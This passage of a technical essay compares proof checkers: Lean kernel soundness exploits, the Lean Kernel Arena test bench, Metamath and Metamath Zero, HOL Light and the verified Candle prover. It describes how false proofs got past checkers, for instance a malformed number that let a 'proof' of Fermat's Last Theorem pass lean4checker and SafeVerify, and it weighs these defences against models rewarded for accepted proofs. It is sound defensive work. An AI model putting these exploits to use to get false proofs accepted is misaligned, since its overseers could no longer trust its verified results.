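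De Moura gives the example of an arithmetic bug, which he dates to 2022, where nanoda rejected the false proof. This is direct evidence that the checkers fail differently, since one program accepted the proof and the other rejected it. But nanoda was not ready for Lean 4 until January 2024. If the date is right, somebody most likely ran nanoda on the false proof afterwards, and the case shows only that a second checker could have caught the error at the time.

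*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, January 2026) describes a fault with a different cause. A metaprogram put a malformed object where the kernel expects a natural number, and the kernel's fast arithmetic gave contradictory answers when comparing it with an ordinary number. Hanson used this to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof passed lean4checker and SafeVerify, and the axiom report listed a single standard axiom.

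Comparator rejected the same proof because lean4export, when it exported the malformed object as text, turned it into an ordinary number for which the proof did not work. SafeVerify reads compiled files, which can preserve the malformed object exactly. Within six hours, GasStationManager changed SafeVerify to reject the kind of unsafe definition the trick relied on.

Böving thought the numbers were a distraction. The kernel assumes that every object in memory was built properly, and testing this each time would be too slow. For example, it compares two expressions using a short code stored with each one, and Böving was almost willing to bet that somebody could exploit a false code. In his view, the only consistent defence is not to load compiled files from an untrusted author. Hanson was not sure whether to call his discovery a soundness bug.

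Hanson's fault and the arithmetic bug that nanoda rejected are different, although both involve how the kernel handles numbers. De Moura's example is probably different from Himmel's fault too, unless he has the year wrong, because he fixed Himmel's in January 2021. Comparator did not yet run nanoda in January 2026, so the official kernel itself rejected Hanson's proof after export. His case is good evidence for exporting a proof before checking it, but it is not evidence about whether differently written checkers fail differently.

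Lean's developers have since reduced the risk from GMP. According to Lean's release notes for August 2026, the kernel now rejects any number larger than 128 megabytes unless the user raises the limit. The limit keeps the kernel's arithmetic to sizes at which GMP has had plenty of use. The portable Linux releases had until then used GMP 6.1.2, an old version, according to the same notes.

### The Lean Kernel Arena

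Breitner opened the Lean Kernel Arena in January 2026 as a public test bench that runs checkers on a collection of export files and publishes the results. By late February it had five entries: the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, a deliberately simple kernel Breitner had written in Lean, and an unfinished one in Python. De Moura counted 7 kernels and 133 benchmarks in March. A copy of the site from 28 November lists 277 tests and 36 entries, two of which are versions of the official kernel. The entries include programs in Haskell, COBOL, Fortran, x86 assembly and the typesetting language TeX.

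Of the 277 tests, 97 contain an invalid proof that the checker should reject and 150 contain only valid ones. The other 30 are corner cases with no agreed answer, where the arena's maintainers know of no danger in either verdict. By purpose, the 247 tests with a known answer divide as follows:

| Purpose | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| Tutorial, with small files that each use one feature of the logic | 141 |
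| Speed, on inputs that are slow for a badly designed checker | 46 |
| Exports of libraries and projects, including Mathlib | 9 |
| Other tests, mostly of particular faults and features | 51 |

The arena ranks entries first by how many invalid proofs they accept. It then considers how many valid proofs they reject, how long they take on Mathlib, and how many tests they decline. A checker may decline a test that uses a feature it doesn't support, and a crash or a timeout also counts as declining. Declined tests don't affect the correctness scores, so a checker can have a perfect soundness score and still be of little practical use. Breitner's simple kernel accepts no invalid proofs in the November results but declines 45 of the 150 valid ones.

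Breitner said in February that writing the tests had already helped to find and fix problems in both nanoda and lean4lean. At launch, for example, nanoda accepted a "theorem" whose statement was not a proposition. Nobody can derive a contradiction from this, but the official kernel rejects such theorems. Bailey added the missing check within an hour of Hanson asking about it.

### What a clean score is worth

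In the November copy, 15 of the 36 entries reject all 97 invalid proofs. Another 12 accept none but decline at least one, and the remaining nine accept between one and six. One of these nine, vow-lean-kernel, accepts two invalid proofs, although Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes it as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts".

A clean score shows that a checker avoids mistakes somebody has already thought of, but an attacker will look for a fault that has no test yet. The 97 invalid proofs are far from a random sample of the ones an attacker might try. People wrote many of them because a particular checker had a particular fault, and anyone can download most of the collection and repair a checker until it passes. With a random sample, a clean score would make it unlikely that more than about 3 per cent of the rest would succeed, but this collection cannot support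 that estimate.

Accepting Mathlib is evidence that a checker implements most of the logic properly, because Mathlib covers a wide range of ordinary mathematics. It is weaker evidence that the checker rejects invalid proofs, since Mathlib contains few of the odd declarations that tend to trigger soundness bugs, and a program that accepted everything would also pass.

According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*, the arena also cannot distinguish nanoda's rejections from its other failures, and reports them all as rejections. Any of nanoda's 97 correct answers might therefore be a crash. A crash keeps a false proof out, but it doesn't show that nanoda applies the right rule. The two valid files that nanoda declines appear, from the test names, to number their entries out of order or with gaps, which doesn't affect soundness.

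The 36 entries include fewer than 36 independent checkers. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"*, that entry began as a copy of nanoda's code with a different treatment of variables. Two others, kefir and pestka, are each listed again as a WebAssembly build with the same version number.

The corner cases give a rough idea of how much independence matters. Both nanoda and the official kernel finish 28 of the 30, and they disagree on five. Nanobruijn, an offshoot of nanoda, gives the same result as nanoda on all 30. So separately written checkers do behave differently in corner cases, which supports de Moura's premise. However, differences in harmless cases do not prove that there will be differences in dangerous ones, and six of the nine entries that accept invalid proofs accept the same invalid proof.

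The arena may also reduce the variety among checkers that the argument depends on. Breitner has said that there is little else to use as a specification besides the official kernel, and that it is often unclear whether a detail of its behaviour is required or accidental. He would prefer checkers to agree even on cosmetic points. The 30 unscored cases leave some room for disagreement, but a developer who treats every other difference from the official kernel as a bug will eventually copy one of its mistakes.

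## The case for a checker small enough to read: Metamath and HOL Light

Anyone who writes a checker for Lean has little to work from except the official kernel. Metamath, a formal language that Norman Megill created in 1990, has a specification about four pages long, according to the Metamath home page. Metamath's users rely on a short checker for safety, and the language is simple enough that many people have written one. Carneiro (2021), in *Mathematics in the Computer*, calls writing a Metamath verifier "a weekend project". HOL Light also has a very short kernel, but it runs in the same program as its users' code, which affects what an outsider can recheck.

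### How Metamath checks a proof

Lean's kernel has built-in rules for functions, inductive types and arithmetic. A Metamath verifier has none of these, or even a built-in notion of a formula. Each Metamath file declares its own symbols, grammar and axioms, all in the same notation. The verifier treats a grammar rule such as "if t and r are terms, then so is (t + r)" as another axiom.

The Metamath book introduces the language with a small demonstration file about zero, addition and equality. Its one theorem, adapted from a logic textbook by Elliott Mendelson, is t = t. The file has an axiom that (t + 0) = t and another that two things equal to the same thing are equal to each other. The proof uses the first axiom twice, so that both things equal to t + 0 are t, and the second axiom then gives t = t.

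In Metamath, a proof is a list of labels, each naming an earlier statement in the file. The verifier reads the list from left to right and keeps a stack, a pile of results to which it adds and from which it removes at the top. These are the labels that the proof uses, where "wff" means a well-formed formula and ⊢ marks a statement as proved:

| Label | Removes from the stack | Adds to the stack |
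|---|---|---|
| `tt` | nothing | term t |
| `tze` | nothing | term 0 |
| `tpl` | term t, term r | term (t + r) |
| `weq` | term t, term r | wff t = r |
| `wim` | wff P, wff Q | wff (P → Q) |
| `a1` | term t, term r, term s | ⊢ (t = r → (t = s → r = s)) |
| `a2` | term t | ⊢ (t + 0) = t |
| `mp` | wff P, wff Q, ⊢ P, ⊢ (P → Q) | ⊢ Q |

The letters t, r, s, P and Q are variables, and the verifier works out what to put in their place. When it meets the label of an axiom or an earlier theorem, it does the following:

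1. It removes one entry from the stack for each of the statement's hypotheses.
2. It reads the substitution off the entries that begin with "term" or "wff". If `tpl` finds "term t" and "term 0", for example, then t stays t and 0 replaces r.
3. It makes the same substitution in the remaining hypotheses and confirms that they match the other removed entries symbol for symbol.
4. It makes the substitution in the conclusion and puts the result on the stack.

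At the end, the stack must hold a single entry identical to the theorem. The proof of t = t has 34 labels. In the listing below, X stands for (t + 0) = t and Y stands for t = t, although the verifier handles the full strings. The top of the stack is on the right. From line 11 to line 33, the dots stand for the three entries on the stack after line 10, which don't change until the last step.

```
 1  tt    term t
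 2  tze   term t,  term 0
 3  tpl   term (t + 0)
 4  tt    term (t + 0),  term t
 5  weq   wff X
 6  tt    wff X,  term t
 7  tt    wff X,  term t,  term t
 8  weq   wff X,  wff Y
 9  tt    wff X,  wff Y,  term t
10  a2    wff X,  wff Y,  ⊢ X
11  tt    ...  term t
12  tze   ...  term t,  term 0
13  tpl   ...  term (t + 0)
14  tt    ...  term (t + 0),  term t
15  weq   ...  wff X
16  tt    ...  wff X,  term t
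17  tze   ...  wff X,  term t,  term 0
18  tpl   ...  wff X,  term (t + 0)
19  tt    ...  wff X,  term (t + 0),  term t
20  weq   ...  wff X,  wff X
21  tt    ...  wff X,  wff X,  term t
22  tt    ...  wff X,  wff X,  term t,  term t
23  weq   ...  wff X,  wff X,  wff Y
24  wim   ...  wff X,  wff (X → Y)
25  tt    ...  wff X,  wff (X → Y),  term t
26  a2    ...  wff X,  wff (X → Y),  ⊢ X
27  tt    ...  wff X,  wff (X → Y),  ⊢ X,  term t
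28  tze   ...  wff X,  wff (X → Y),  ⊢ X,  term t,  term 0
29  tpl   ...  wff X,  wff (X → Y),  ⊢ X,  term (t + 0)
30  tt    ...  wff X,  wff (X → Y),  ⊢ X,  term (t + 0),  term t
31  tt    ...  wff X,  wff (X → Y),  ⊢ X,  term (t + 0),  term t,  term t
32  a1    ...  wff X,  wff (X → Y),  ⊢ X,  ⊢ (X → (X → Y))
33  mp    ...  ⊢ (X → Y)
34  mp    ⊢ Y
```

Only five of the labels (`a2` twice, `a1` once and `mp` twice) are steps a logician would write down. The other 29 establish that strings of symbols are legitimate terms and formulas. In line 33, `mp` removes four entries. The first two set P to X and Q to (X → Y), so the other two must be ⊢ X and ⊢ (X → (X → Y)), and they are. If they had differed by a single symbol, the verifier would have rejected the proof.

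The demonstration file doesn't need the one remaining check because it has no quantifiers ("for all x", "there exists an x"). Standard logic has an axiom that φ implies "for all x, φ" if φ does not mention x. If someone could replace φ with x = 0, the axiom would read "if x is zero, then everything is zero". To prevent this, a file with this axiom declares x and φ distinct, and the verifier rejects any substitution in which their replacements share a variable. If one replacement contains y and the other contains z, the theorem being proved must also declare y and z distinct. *Metamath Zero* (Carneiro, 2019) says this is essentially the whole algorithm. In the Python verifier that Philip Zucker excerpts on his website, an axiom or theorem is a record with just four parts: the pairs of distinct variables, the variables with their types, the logical hypotheses and the statement.

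### The verifiers and what they leave unchecked

In 2019 Carneiro counted 17 Metamath verifiers, written in almost as many programming languages. The Metamath home page lists five, in C, Java, Rust, C++ and Python, that routinely check the main library, set.mm, which builds mathematics from the axioms of set theory. The Python verifier, by Raph Levien, is short enough to read in one sitting. The home page gives its length as 300 lines, while the documentation for Eqthy, another small proof language, gives about 630, perhaps because the program has grown or because the two counts treat comments differently.

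The verifiers are also fast. According to Carneiro, the original C program took about 8 seconds to check set.mm, and the fastest verifier at the time took less than one. Klooster (2021), in *Metamath verifier in Zig*, reported about 5 seconds on one core of an older laptop for a verifier he had not tried to optimise. In July 2026 a contributor to set.mm wrote on Hacker News that a run over more than 47,000 theorems had taken 6.35 seconds, and that the project runs several people's verifiers on every proposed change. Carneiro estimated in 2021 that set.mm compiles about 1,000 times faster than Mathlib. That comparison overstates Metamath's advantage, because compiling Mathlib includes running the tactics that find the proofs, whereas set.mm already contains every step. Still, a laboratory that trains models would have much less reason to skip a full check if it took milliseconds.

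A Metamath verifier treats a definition as just another axiom. A careless or dishonest definition can therefore make the whole system contradictory, and a verifier that follows the specification perfectly will accept it. Carneiro found that only one of the 17 verifiers, mmj2, could also check definitions. According to nLab, a wiki for mathematicians, the rules for checking definitions are more complicated than substitution. They also work only for databases similar to set.mm. The setup recommended on the Metamath home page exempts four definitions from the check, including the one for "if and only if", so people have to make sure for themselves that those four are harmless.

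Metamath treats formulas as strings of symbols, so an ambiguous grammar can also let a false proof through. Carneiro gives the example of a grammar that does not require parentheses around an implication. The string ⊥ → ⊥ → ⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction, could then mean ⊥ → (⊥ → ⊥), which is true, or (⊥ → ⊥) → ⊥, which is false. A proof could establish the string under its true reading and then use it under the false one to derive ⊥. The grammar of set.mm is unambiguous, but the verifiers do not check this.

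The two gaps matter little to the contributors to set.mm, who read each other's additions, but they matter a great deal if the author is a model rewarded for accepted proofs. An organiser could forbid new axioms in submissions, but in Metamath that would also forbid new definitions, which few serious proofs can do without.

### Metamath Zero

Carneiro designed Metamath Zero to close these gaps while keeping the checker small. It stores formulas as trees, so a string with two readings cannot cause a contradiction. It treats definitions as abbreviations that the verifier can unfold, not as axioms. It also splits every theorem across two files. The `.mm0` file is a readable specification with the axioms, the necessary definitions and the statements to prove, but no proofs. The `.mmb` file holds the proofs in binary form and can add definitions and lemmas, but no axioms.

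Comparator's challenge file later gave Lean users a similar separation. Carneiro had hostile submissions in mind from the start. He imagines a competition to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in which the organiser publishes the specification and receives "gigabytes-long machine learned proofs", some of them in bad faith. The organiser should need to read only the specification, which would have to define whole numbers and powers but none of the advanced theory that the proof uses. Keeping only the definitions in set.mm would cut its formal content by more than 99 per cent.

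The proof format spares the verifier from searching. Unlike a Lean export file, an `.mmb` file lists every unfolding of a definition. It also refers to earlier expressions by number, so the verifier builds each expression once and can test whether two are equal by comparing their memory addresses. Checking time therefore grows roughly in proportion to the length of the proof, except in contrived cases. Carneiro translated set.mm into this format and checked it in about 195 milliseconds, using less than a megabyte of working memory. However, the translation left set.mm's definitions as axioms, so this record time doesn't include the check on definitions that was one of the reasons for designing the new system.

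The larger aim is a verifier whose machine code is proved correct. Carneiro wants to prove, inside Metamath Zero, that if this code runs on an ordinary Linux computer and reports success, then every theorem in the specification is provable from the stated axioms. The proof needs a formal model of the processor, but the verifier is simple enough that the model only has to cover about 25 kinds of instruction. He points out that a verifier that rejected everything would also satisfy the theorem, so someone must also run the program and see it accept real proofs.

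The main proof has not been completed, though much of the groundwork exists. By 2019 Carneiro had proved about 1,000 theorems of basic logic and arithmetic and had written specifications for the rest. By July 2026 the Metamath Zero repository contained formal descriptions of the language and the processor, with proof files for both, and he had built a compiler intended to produce machine code together with proofs about it. The repository includes a statement of the final correctness theorem, with its proof to follow "eventually". For now, users have the same grounds for trusting the verifier as for trusting any other short program, which is that people can read and test it.

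The design has attracted other developers. *Carnap Ten Years Later* (2026) describes a separate verifier, written in Zig, that can run in a web browser. Users can add a new logic by declaring its symbols and axioms as data, without changing the trusted code.

### HOL Light and the LCF design

HOL Light takes its design from LCF, a proof assistant that Robin Milner built in 1972. *The Supervisionary proof-checking kernel* (2022) explains that the kernel and the automation in such systems are usually written in the same programming language, and that only the kernel can authenticate theorems. In HOL Light that language is OCaml, and theorems are values of a protected type called `thm`. Other code can read these values and pass them around, but it can create new ones only by calling the kernel's functions. One of these functions takes a theorem that p = q and a theorem that p, checks that the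 two occurrences of p agree, and returns a theorem that q. The kernel has ten such rules, along with a few axioms and functions for adding definitions.

A HOL Light user can write a program of any size to search for proofs, and OCaml's type checker will reject it if it tries to make a theorem without using the kernel's rules. Paulson (2017), in *Computational Logic*, says this lets users add their own code without compromising correctness. The kernel is about 500 lines in a single file, according to a commenter on Hacker News, and contains almost no computation. If a proof depends on evaluating a function, code outside the kernel has to derive the result through the basic rules, one equation at a time.

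A HOL Light theorem records its assumptions and conclusion but not its proof, so once the session ends, a second checker has nothing to read. Rechecking the theorem requires running the author's OCaml program again, but replay was supposed to avoid running untrusted code. The alternative is to change the kernel so that it logs every call to a rule. holtrace (2025) includes a separate checker, written in C, for recorded HOL proofs of this kind. It stops with an error as soon as an internal check fails. Recorded proofs have the same advantages as Lean's export files, but they are also large.

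Without a recording, HOL Light's safety depends on both OCaml and the 500 lines. Carneiro recounts that John Harrison, who wrote HOL Light, verified a model of its kernel in 2006 and noted that a user could break soundness because OCaml allowed programs to alter strings. HOL Light uses strings for names, so a program could rename part of a theorem after the kernel had approved it. OCaml has since made ordinary strings unalterable by default but still has functions that override the type checker. Carneiro's answer is to run the verifier as a separate process, so that faults elsewhere in the proof assistant can't interfere with it. Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, instead replaces OCaml with a language whose compiler has a correctness proof.

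### Paulson's question

Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, discussed the size of Lean's kernel in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a July 2026 post on his blog Machine Logic. He was responding to the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. He said he wasn't gloating, since people had found soundness bugs in Isabelle too and might find another the next day. But the fault was in Lean's handling of nested inductive types, and he asked why such complicated machinery had to be in the trusted kernel.

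Isabelle and HOL Light also offer inductive types and recursive functions, but they build them outside the kernel. Untrusted code constructs each new type from simpler notions and derives its properties as theorems. If that code has a bug, the kernel rejects a step and the user sees an error. But a bug in Lean's built-in rules for inductive types can produce a proof of False. According to a reader who quoted his post on Hacker News, Paulson observed that only systems with proof objects (stored proof terms like Lean's) "seemingly need to put everything into the kernel".

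Defenders of dependent type theory, the family of logics that includes Lean's and Rocq's, replied that the kernel has to compute because proofs are stored. If every step of a long calculation had to appear in the proof term, the term would be enormous. In an earlier reply to Paulson on Hacker News, from November 2025, a commenter gave the example of proof by reflection. The user writes a procedure inside the logic, proves once that its answers are correct, and then has the kernel run it on each case. A proof that would otherwise take a million steps can then be a few lines long. As evidence that this works at scale, the commenter cited the work of Georges Gonthier, who used Coq to formally prove the four-colour theorem.

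Others said on Hacker News that users of Rocq and Lean want functions they can run. They argued that in classical set theory, proving that a function exists may give no way to calculate its values. The developer of Practal, another proof assistant, replied that this is a matter of preference rather than something the logic requires. Isabelle users write a program in the system's ordinary language and export it as code, without needing proof objects. Practal's developer would start with a simple semantics and add faster procedures to the kernel only after proving them correct.

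Rocq's kernel needs to check that recursive functions terminate. One commenter said the same of Lean, but Lean's elaborator translates recursive definitions into recursors, which the kernel has built in, so Lean has already moved some of this work out of the kernel. Paulson's question can therefore be asked about each feature of Lean's kernel. Nested inductive types look like the best candidate for removal, because the kernel already reduces them to simpler ones, which untrusted code could in principle do instead. Fast arithmetic would be much harder to give up. In the LCF design, a mistake in most of the logical work can't create a false theorem. Another commenter overlooked this benefit in objecting that every proof assistant has to do all this work somewhere.

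### How far smallness helps

Short checkers have bugs too. A commenter on Hacker News reports finding soundness bugs in a couple of major Metamath verifiers, and blames how few people use Metamath and how few of those read the verifiers' code. The comment doesn't describe the bugs, but it shows that a program can be short enough to read and still have few readers. In the discussion of Paulson's post, someone claimed that Lean has had more soundness bugs than any other prover because of its advanced features. Far more people have also been looking for bugs in Lean lately, so we can't infer much about how many remain by comparing totals. Carneiro thinks that the number of bugs rises in proportion to a program's length, and concludes that a verifier should be as simple as possible. He doesn't think simplicity is enough, because even a very short program is more likely to contain a mistake than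 the computer is to make one, so he also wants a machine-checked proof that the verifier is correct.

Metamath proofs can be stored compactly. Expanding every step turns a two-line argument into 34 labels, but the verifiers also accept a compressed notation. In 2019 set.mm took up 34 megabytes and contained about 34,000 proofs, or roughly one kilobyte each including comments. By comparison, exporting Mathlib produces 5.9 gigabytes. Metamath's main drawbacks are the labour it requires and its library's narrower coverage. Carneiro notes that Lean has more institutional support and suits mathematicians better, while Metamath's users largely make their own tools. Mathlib passed 200,000 theorems in 2025, more than four times as many as set.mm has now, and AI companies have built most of their provers around Lean.

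A laboratory that wanted a small checker to verify its model's Lean proofs would need to translate them. The translator would have to spell out every calculation that Lean's kernel does without recording it in the proof, and rebuild inductive types from simpler axioms. Translation can make proofs much larger even between simple systems. According to the Metamath Zero repository, proofs grow about thirtyfold when converted to OpenTheory, an exchange format for HOL Light and its relatives. At that rate, Mathlib's export would grow to nearly 180 gigabytes, and Lean's logic is further from HOL Light's than Metamath Zero's is. HOL Light's logic is also too weak to justify everything that Lean's axioms allow, so a full translation would need extra axioms.

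As with Lean's exporter, the small checker would catch a mistake in the translated proof but not a change in the meaning of the statement. Carneiro met this problem in the other direction when he used number theory from set.mm to prove Dirichlet's theorem on prime numbers in Lean. The translated theorem was about Metamath's natural numbers, and he had to prove that they correspond to Lean's before he could state it in the usual Lean form. Anyone translating a statement from Lean to a smaller system would have to do the same for every definition in it. They would also have to read the axioms, because a translator that turns definitions into axioms, as Carneiro's did for set.mm, can introduce a contradiction that the small checker will accept.

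## The case for a kernel that is itself proved correct: Candle

Candle is a version of the proof assistant HOL Light that counts as a verified checker. *Candle* (Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues, 2022) describes a proof that every theorem the system exports is valid, and this proof covers the machine code that runs. Carneiro has yet to finish his proof that Metamath Zero's verifier is correct. Candle's name combines HOL Light with CakeML, a programming language similar to OCaml whose compiler is also verified.

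HOL Light's kernel is short, but it runs on OCaml, which is far more complex and also has to run whatever code the user types during a session. Candle's developers wanted a proof that covered the kernel, the programming language and the user's code together. They used HOL4, a relative of HOL Light, to carry out and check this proof about Candle.

### From a script to a printed theorem

Abrahamsson (2022), in *A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic*, the doctoral thesis that includes the Candle paper, uses the theorem T ("true") as an example. The proof takes four lines, and a fifth prints the result:

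```
let def = new_basic_definition `T = ((\p:bool. p) = (\p:bool. p))`;;
let a = SYM def;;
let b = REFL `\p:bool. p`;;
let truth = EQ_MP a b;;
Kernel.print_thm truth;;
```

In HOL Light, `\p:bool. p` is the function that takes a proposition p and returns it unchanged. The script defines T as the claim that this function equals itself. `REFL` proves the claim, and `SYM` turns the definition round, so that the claim is on the left and T on the right. `EQ_MP` is the kernel rule that takes theorems p = q and p and returns q, so here it returns T. Candle prints this:

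```
(Sequent nil (Const T (Tyapp bool)))
```

Here `nil` means the theorem has no assumptions, and the rest is the constant T with its type. Candle then prints the theorem's context, which contains the definition of T and the types and constants it depends on. The format is hard to read, but the developers chose it because a program can recover the exact theorem and context from the text.

### What the developers proved at each step

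Proving that a printed theorem is true requires fixing what its symbols mean. Ramana Kumar, Myreen and two colleagues formalised an interpretation of higher-order logic, the logic of HOL Light and HOL4, in set theory. Each type stands for a non-empty set, and each term stands for a member of its type's set. `bool` stands for a set with two members, true and false, and a function type stands for the set of all functions from one set to another. The equals sign stands for a function that returns true exactly when its two arguments are the same. In the definition of T, the inner equation has the same function on both sides, so T stands for true.

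They then proved that the inference rules never lead from true statements to a false one. For `EQ_MP`, if p = q is true, p and q stand for the same member of `bool`, so if p is true, q is too. They proved similar results for the other rules and for the ways of adding definitions. A derivation is a finite series of such steps, so its conclusion is also true in the interpretation.

Candle's developers wrote each kernel function as a mathematical function in HOL4 and proved that it follows the logic's inference rules. A tool then translated each function into CakeML code and generated a HOL4 proof that the code computes the same results. If the CakeML version of `EQ_MP` receives two derivable theorems, these proofs guarantee that any theorem it returns is also derivable.

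The formal semantics of CakeML made this harder because it records almost nothing about types, so the proof could not assume that user code passes a theorem to a function that expects one. The developers therefore began such functions with a test that does nothing when the argument is of the right kind and counts as an error in the semantics when it is not. The compiler removes the test because it has no effect on a correct program, so the test adds no running time.

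A user's script can contain any program, and in HOL Light only OCaml's type checker stops it from making up a theorem. Candle's developers call a value safe if every theorem inside it is derivable and every type and term inside it is well formed. Code is safe if it neither constructs types, terms or theorems directly nor mentions an output channel reserved for the kernel. Candle runs only safe code. The developers proved that safe code, started in a safe state, either finishes in a safe state or runs forever, and in both cases sends only derivable theorems over the kernel's channel. Most of this proof is routine, because most code only moves existing theorems around. New theorems come only from the kernel functions, which the earlier proofs covered.

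The interactive loop reads a piece of input, checks its types, compiles it to machine code, runs it in the same process and repeats. Proving that all of this works as a user would expect would have been a large job, but the developers only needed to prove that the loop never reaches a state for which CakeML's semantics defines no behaviour. They could leave the code that parses and displays formulas unverified, and users can replace it. If the parser misreads a formula, Candle may prove something other than what the user meant, but the result will still be a theorem.

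Finally, the developers ran the CakeML compiler inside HOL4 as a calculation in the logic, which produced a theorem that Candle's source code compiles to specific machine code. By the compiler's correctness theorem, that machine code can do only what the source code could do, except that it may stop early if it runs out of memory or another resource.

Candle takes almost the opposite approach to Comparator. It compiles the author's code, runs it in the same process as the kernel, and relies on a proof that the code cannot interfere with the kernel. Limperg's trick of installing a false theorem directly would fail in Candle, because code that tried it would not count as safe.

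### The end-to-end theorem

Put together, these results give the following theorem about the running program:

```
res ∈ machine_sem (basis_ffi cl fs) ms  ∧  repl_ready_to_run cl fs ms
    ⇒  res ≠ Fail  ∧  ∀e. e ∈ events_of res ⇒ ok_event e
```

The condition on events has its own definition:

```
ok_event (IO_event n out y)  =
    (n = kernel_ffi  ⇒  ∃ctxt th. THM ctxt th  ∧  thm_to_string ctxt th = out)
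```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `ms` | The state of the processor and memory at the start |
| `cl`, `fs` | The command line, and the files and other input |
| `basis_ffi` | A model of the foreign functions, the C code through which Candle reads input and writes output |
| `machine_sem` | All the behaviours that the machine model allows from that start |
| `res` | One of those behaviours, with a list of its input and output events |
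| `Fail` | A run that reaches a state with no defined behaviour |
| `kernel_ffi` | The output channel reserved for the kernel |
| `THM ctxt th` | The rules of higher-order logic allow a derivation of `th` in the context `ctxt` |
| `thm_to_string` | The kernel's printing function |

If a computer starts in a state where Candle is ready to run, the program never does anything undefined, and everything it sends over the kernel's channel is the printed form of a theorem that follows from the printed context by the rules of higher-order logic.

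The formula has one explicit premise, `repl_ready_to_run`, which combines several conditions. The generated machine code must be in memory, and the processor must be about to execute its first instruction. For the proof of the loop's safety, the command line must also contain the option that starts the loop, and the command line and files must be in an acceptable initial state. The definitions contain further assumptions, since the theorem applies to a real computer only if `machine_sem` correctly describes its processor and `basis_ffi` the C code.

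The user's script is input to Candle, and the theorem holds for every possible input. The theorem therefore applies equally to a script from a model rewarded for accepted proofs and one from an honest mathematician.

The printed context still needs checking because Candle, like HOL Light, lets users assume new axioms. If a script adds a contradictory axiom, Candle can derive F, its symbol for false, and print it without violating the end-to-end theorem. The axiom will appear in the context, where a person or a program can find it. Checking the context serves the same purpose as checking Lean's axiom report, but Candle's end-to-end theorem also covers the code that prints the list.

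### Why Gödel's theorem requires a stronger assumption

The end-to-end theorem covers only what the rules allow. To conclude that Candle's theorems are true, or even that it cannot print F from a harmless context, one also needs the proof that the rules are sound. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits what that proof can establish, because no consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

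A soundness proof implies consistency, because if everything derivable is true in the interpretation, and F is false in it, then F is not derivable. HOL4 and Candle have essentially the same logic, so if HOL4 could prove Candle's rules sound without further assumptions, it would also prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it could do that only if it were inconsistent.

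The obstacle to constructing the interpretation is that no type in the logic is large enough to hold it. The logic's axiom of infinity provides an infinite set. The set of all functions from that set to `bool` is larger, the set of all functions from that larger set to `bool` is larger still, and so on. Each type in the logic is at some finite stage of this series, but interpreting the whole logic at once requires a collection with room for every stage.

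John Harrison dealt with this in two ways in 2006. He proved in HOL Light that the logic without the axiom of infinity is consistent, which is possible because every type can then stand for a finite set. He also proved the full logic consistent after adding an axiom that provides a larger universe of sets. Kumar and colleagues instead made the existence of a suitable universe of sets a premise of their soundness theorem. A contradictory axiom would make everything in HOL4 provable, whereas a false premise would only make this one theorem useless.

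The more recent *HOL in HOL* (2026) makes the same division, treating soundness and consistency with and without infinity. It cites formal proofs by Christoph Benzmüller and Daniel Kirchner, whose version with infinity also works over a set-theoretic universe.

Few mathematicians would object to the extra assumption, because the usual axioms of set theory already imply that a large enough universe exists. A proof without the assumption would also be less convincing than it sounds, since an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency.

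### How earlier work led to Candle

Harrison's 2006 proof left out the rules for adding definitions and had no formal connection to the OCaml program that people used. In 2013 Myreen, Owens and Kumar reported in *Steps towards Verified Implementations of HOL Light* that they had produced verified code for every kernel function. They still had to extend Harrison's soundness proof and show that the programming language prevents code outside the kernel from making up theorems.

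In papers of 2014 and 2016, Kumar and colleagues extended the soundness proof, including to definitions. According to *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014), this work closed two gaps in the OCaml version: mutable strings and the ability to override the type checker. Candle's developers later supplied the proof about other code. Candle combines type checking with a direct check of the user's code, instead of relying on the language's module system as planned in 2013.

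Before Candle, Jared Davis and Myreen had already proved a proof assistant correct down to machine code. Their system, Milawa, runs on a verified version of the programming language Lisp. It can also use its own proof checker to verify a more capable one, switch to that one and repeat. As far as Abrahamsson and his co-authors know, no prover with HOL Light's design can do this. However, Milawa's logic has no quantifiers, so it is much less expressive than higher-order logic, and its Lisp system is simpler than the compilers behind HOL Light and HOL4.

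The compiler proof matters because other verified checkers lack one. Tobias Nipkow and Simon Roßkopf verified a checker for Isabelle's proof terms, but users have to trust its compiler and runtime, as well as an unverified program that converts Isabelle's internal proofs into the form the checker reads.

Abrahamsson published a simpler verified program in 2020. It reads recorded proofs in the OpenTheory format, runs each step through Candle's kernel and prints the resulting theorems or an error. Its correctness proof also covers its machine code. For proofs from an untrusted model, this checker has an advantage over the full Candle system because it reads plain data and never runs code written by the model. However, it needs a recorded proof, and HOL Light does not normally record proofs.

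### Fast computation in a larger kernel

HOL Light keeps computation outside its kernel, which makes computation slower. Abrahamsson and Myreen (2023), in *Fast, Verified Computation for Candle*, give the example of summing the list 5, 9, 1. HOL Light and related systems represent a number by its binary digits, so 5 is `Bit1 (Bit0 (Bit1 0))`. To prove that the total is 15, the system searches for an equation that matches the current expression, applies it, rebuilds the expression and repeats this for each digit of each addition.

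Abrahamsson and Myreen added a function to Candle's kernel that does the calculation directly, in four steps:

1. It converts the expression into a simpler internal form.
2. It computes the result using CakeML's own large integers.
3. It converts the result back into a formula.
4. It returns a theorem that the original expression equals the result.

To prove this sound, they showed that the ordinary rules could have derived the same equation. Candle does not have to construct that derivation, because the proof guarantees that one exists. The kernel cannot treat `+` as addition automatically, since arithmetic is not built in and a user might define the symbol differently. In the initial version, which could only add, the user had to supply theorems each time showing that the symbols obey the expected equations, and the kernel checked those theorems before computing.

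The fault Himmel found in Lean was a mismatch between the kernel's native arithmetic and a logical definition. Candle's developers could not have completed its soundness proof with such a mismatch in the kernel. Tests can compare the arithmetic with the definition on many inputs, but the proof covers every input, including a zero divisor.

In Abrahamsson and Myreen's experiments, the new function was several orders of magnitude faster than its counterparts in other HOL provers. CakeML's *Benchmarks used for ITP 2023 submission* includes a test based on the Game of Life, in which simple rules repeatedly update a grid of cells. This speedup applies to proofs that depend on calculation, and a proof made up mostly of ordinary reasoning would gain much less.

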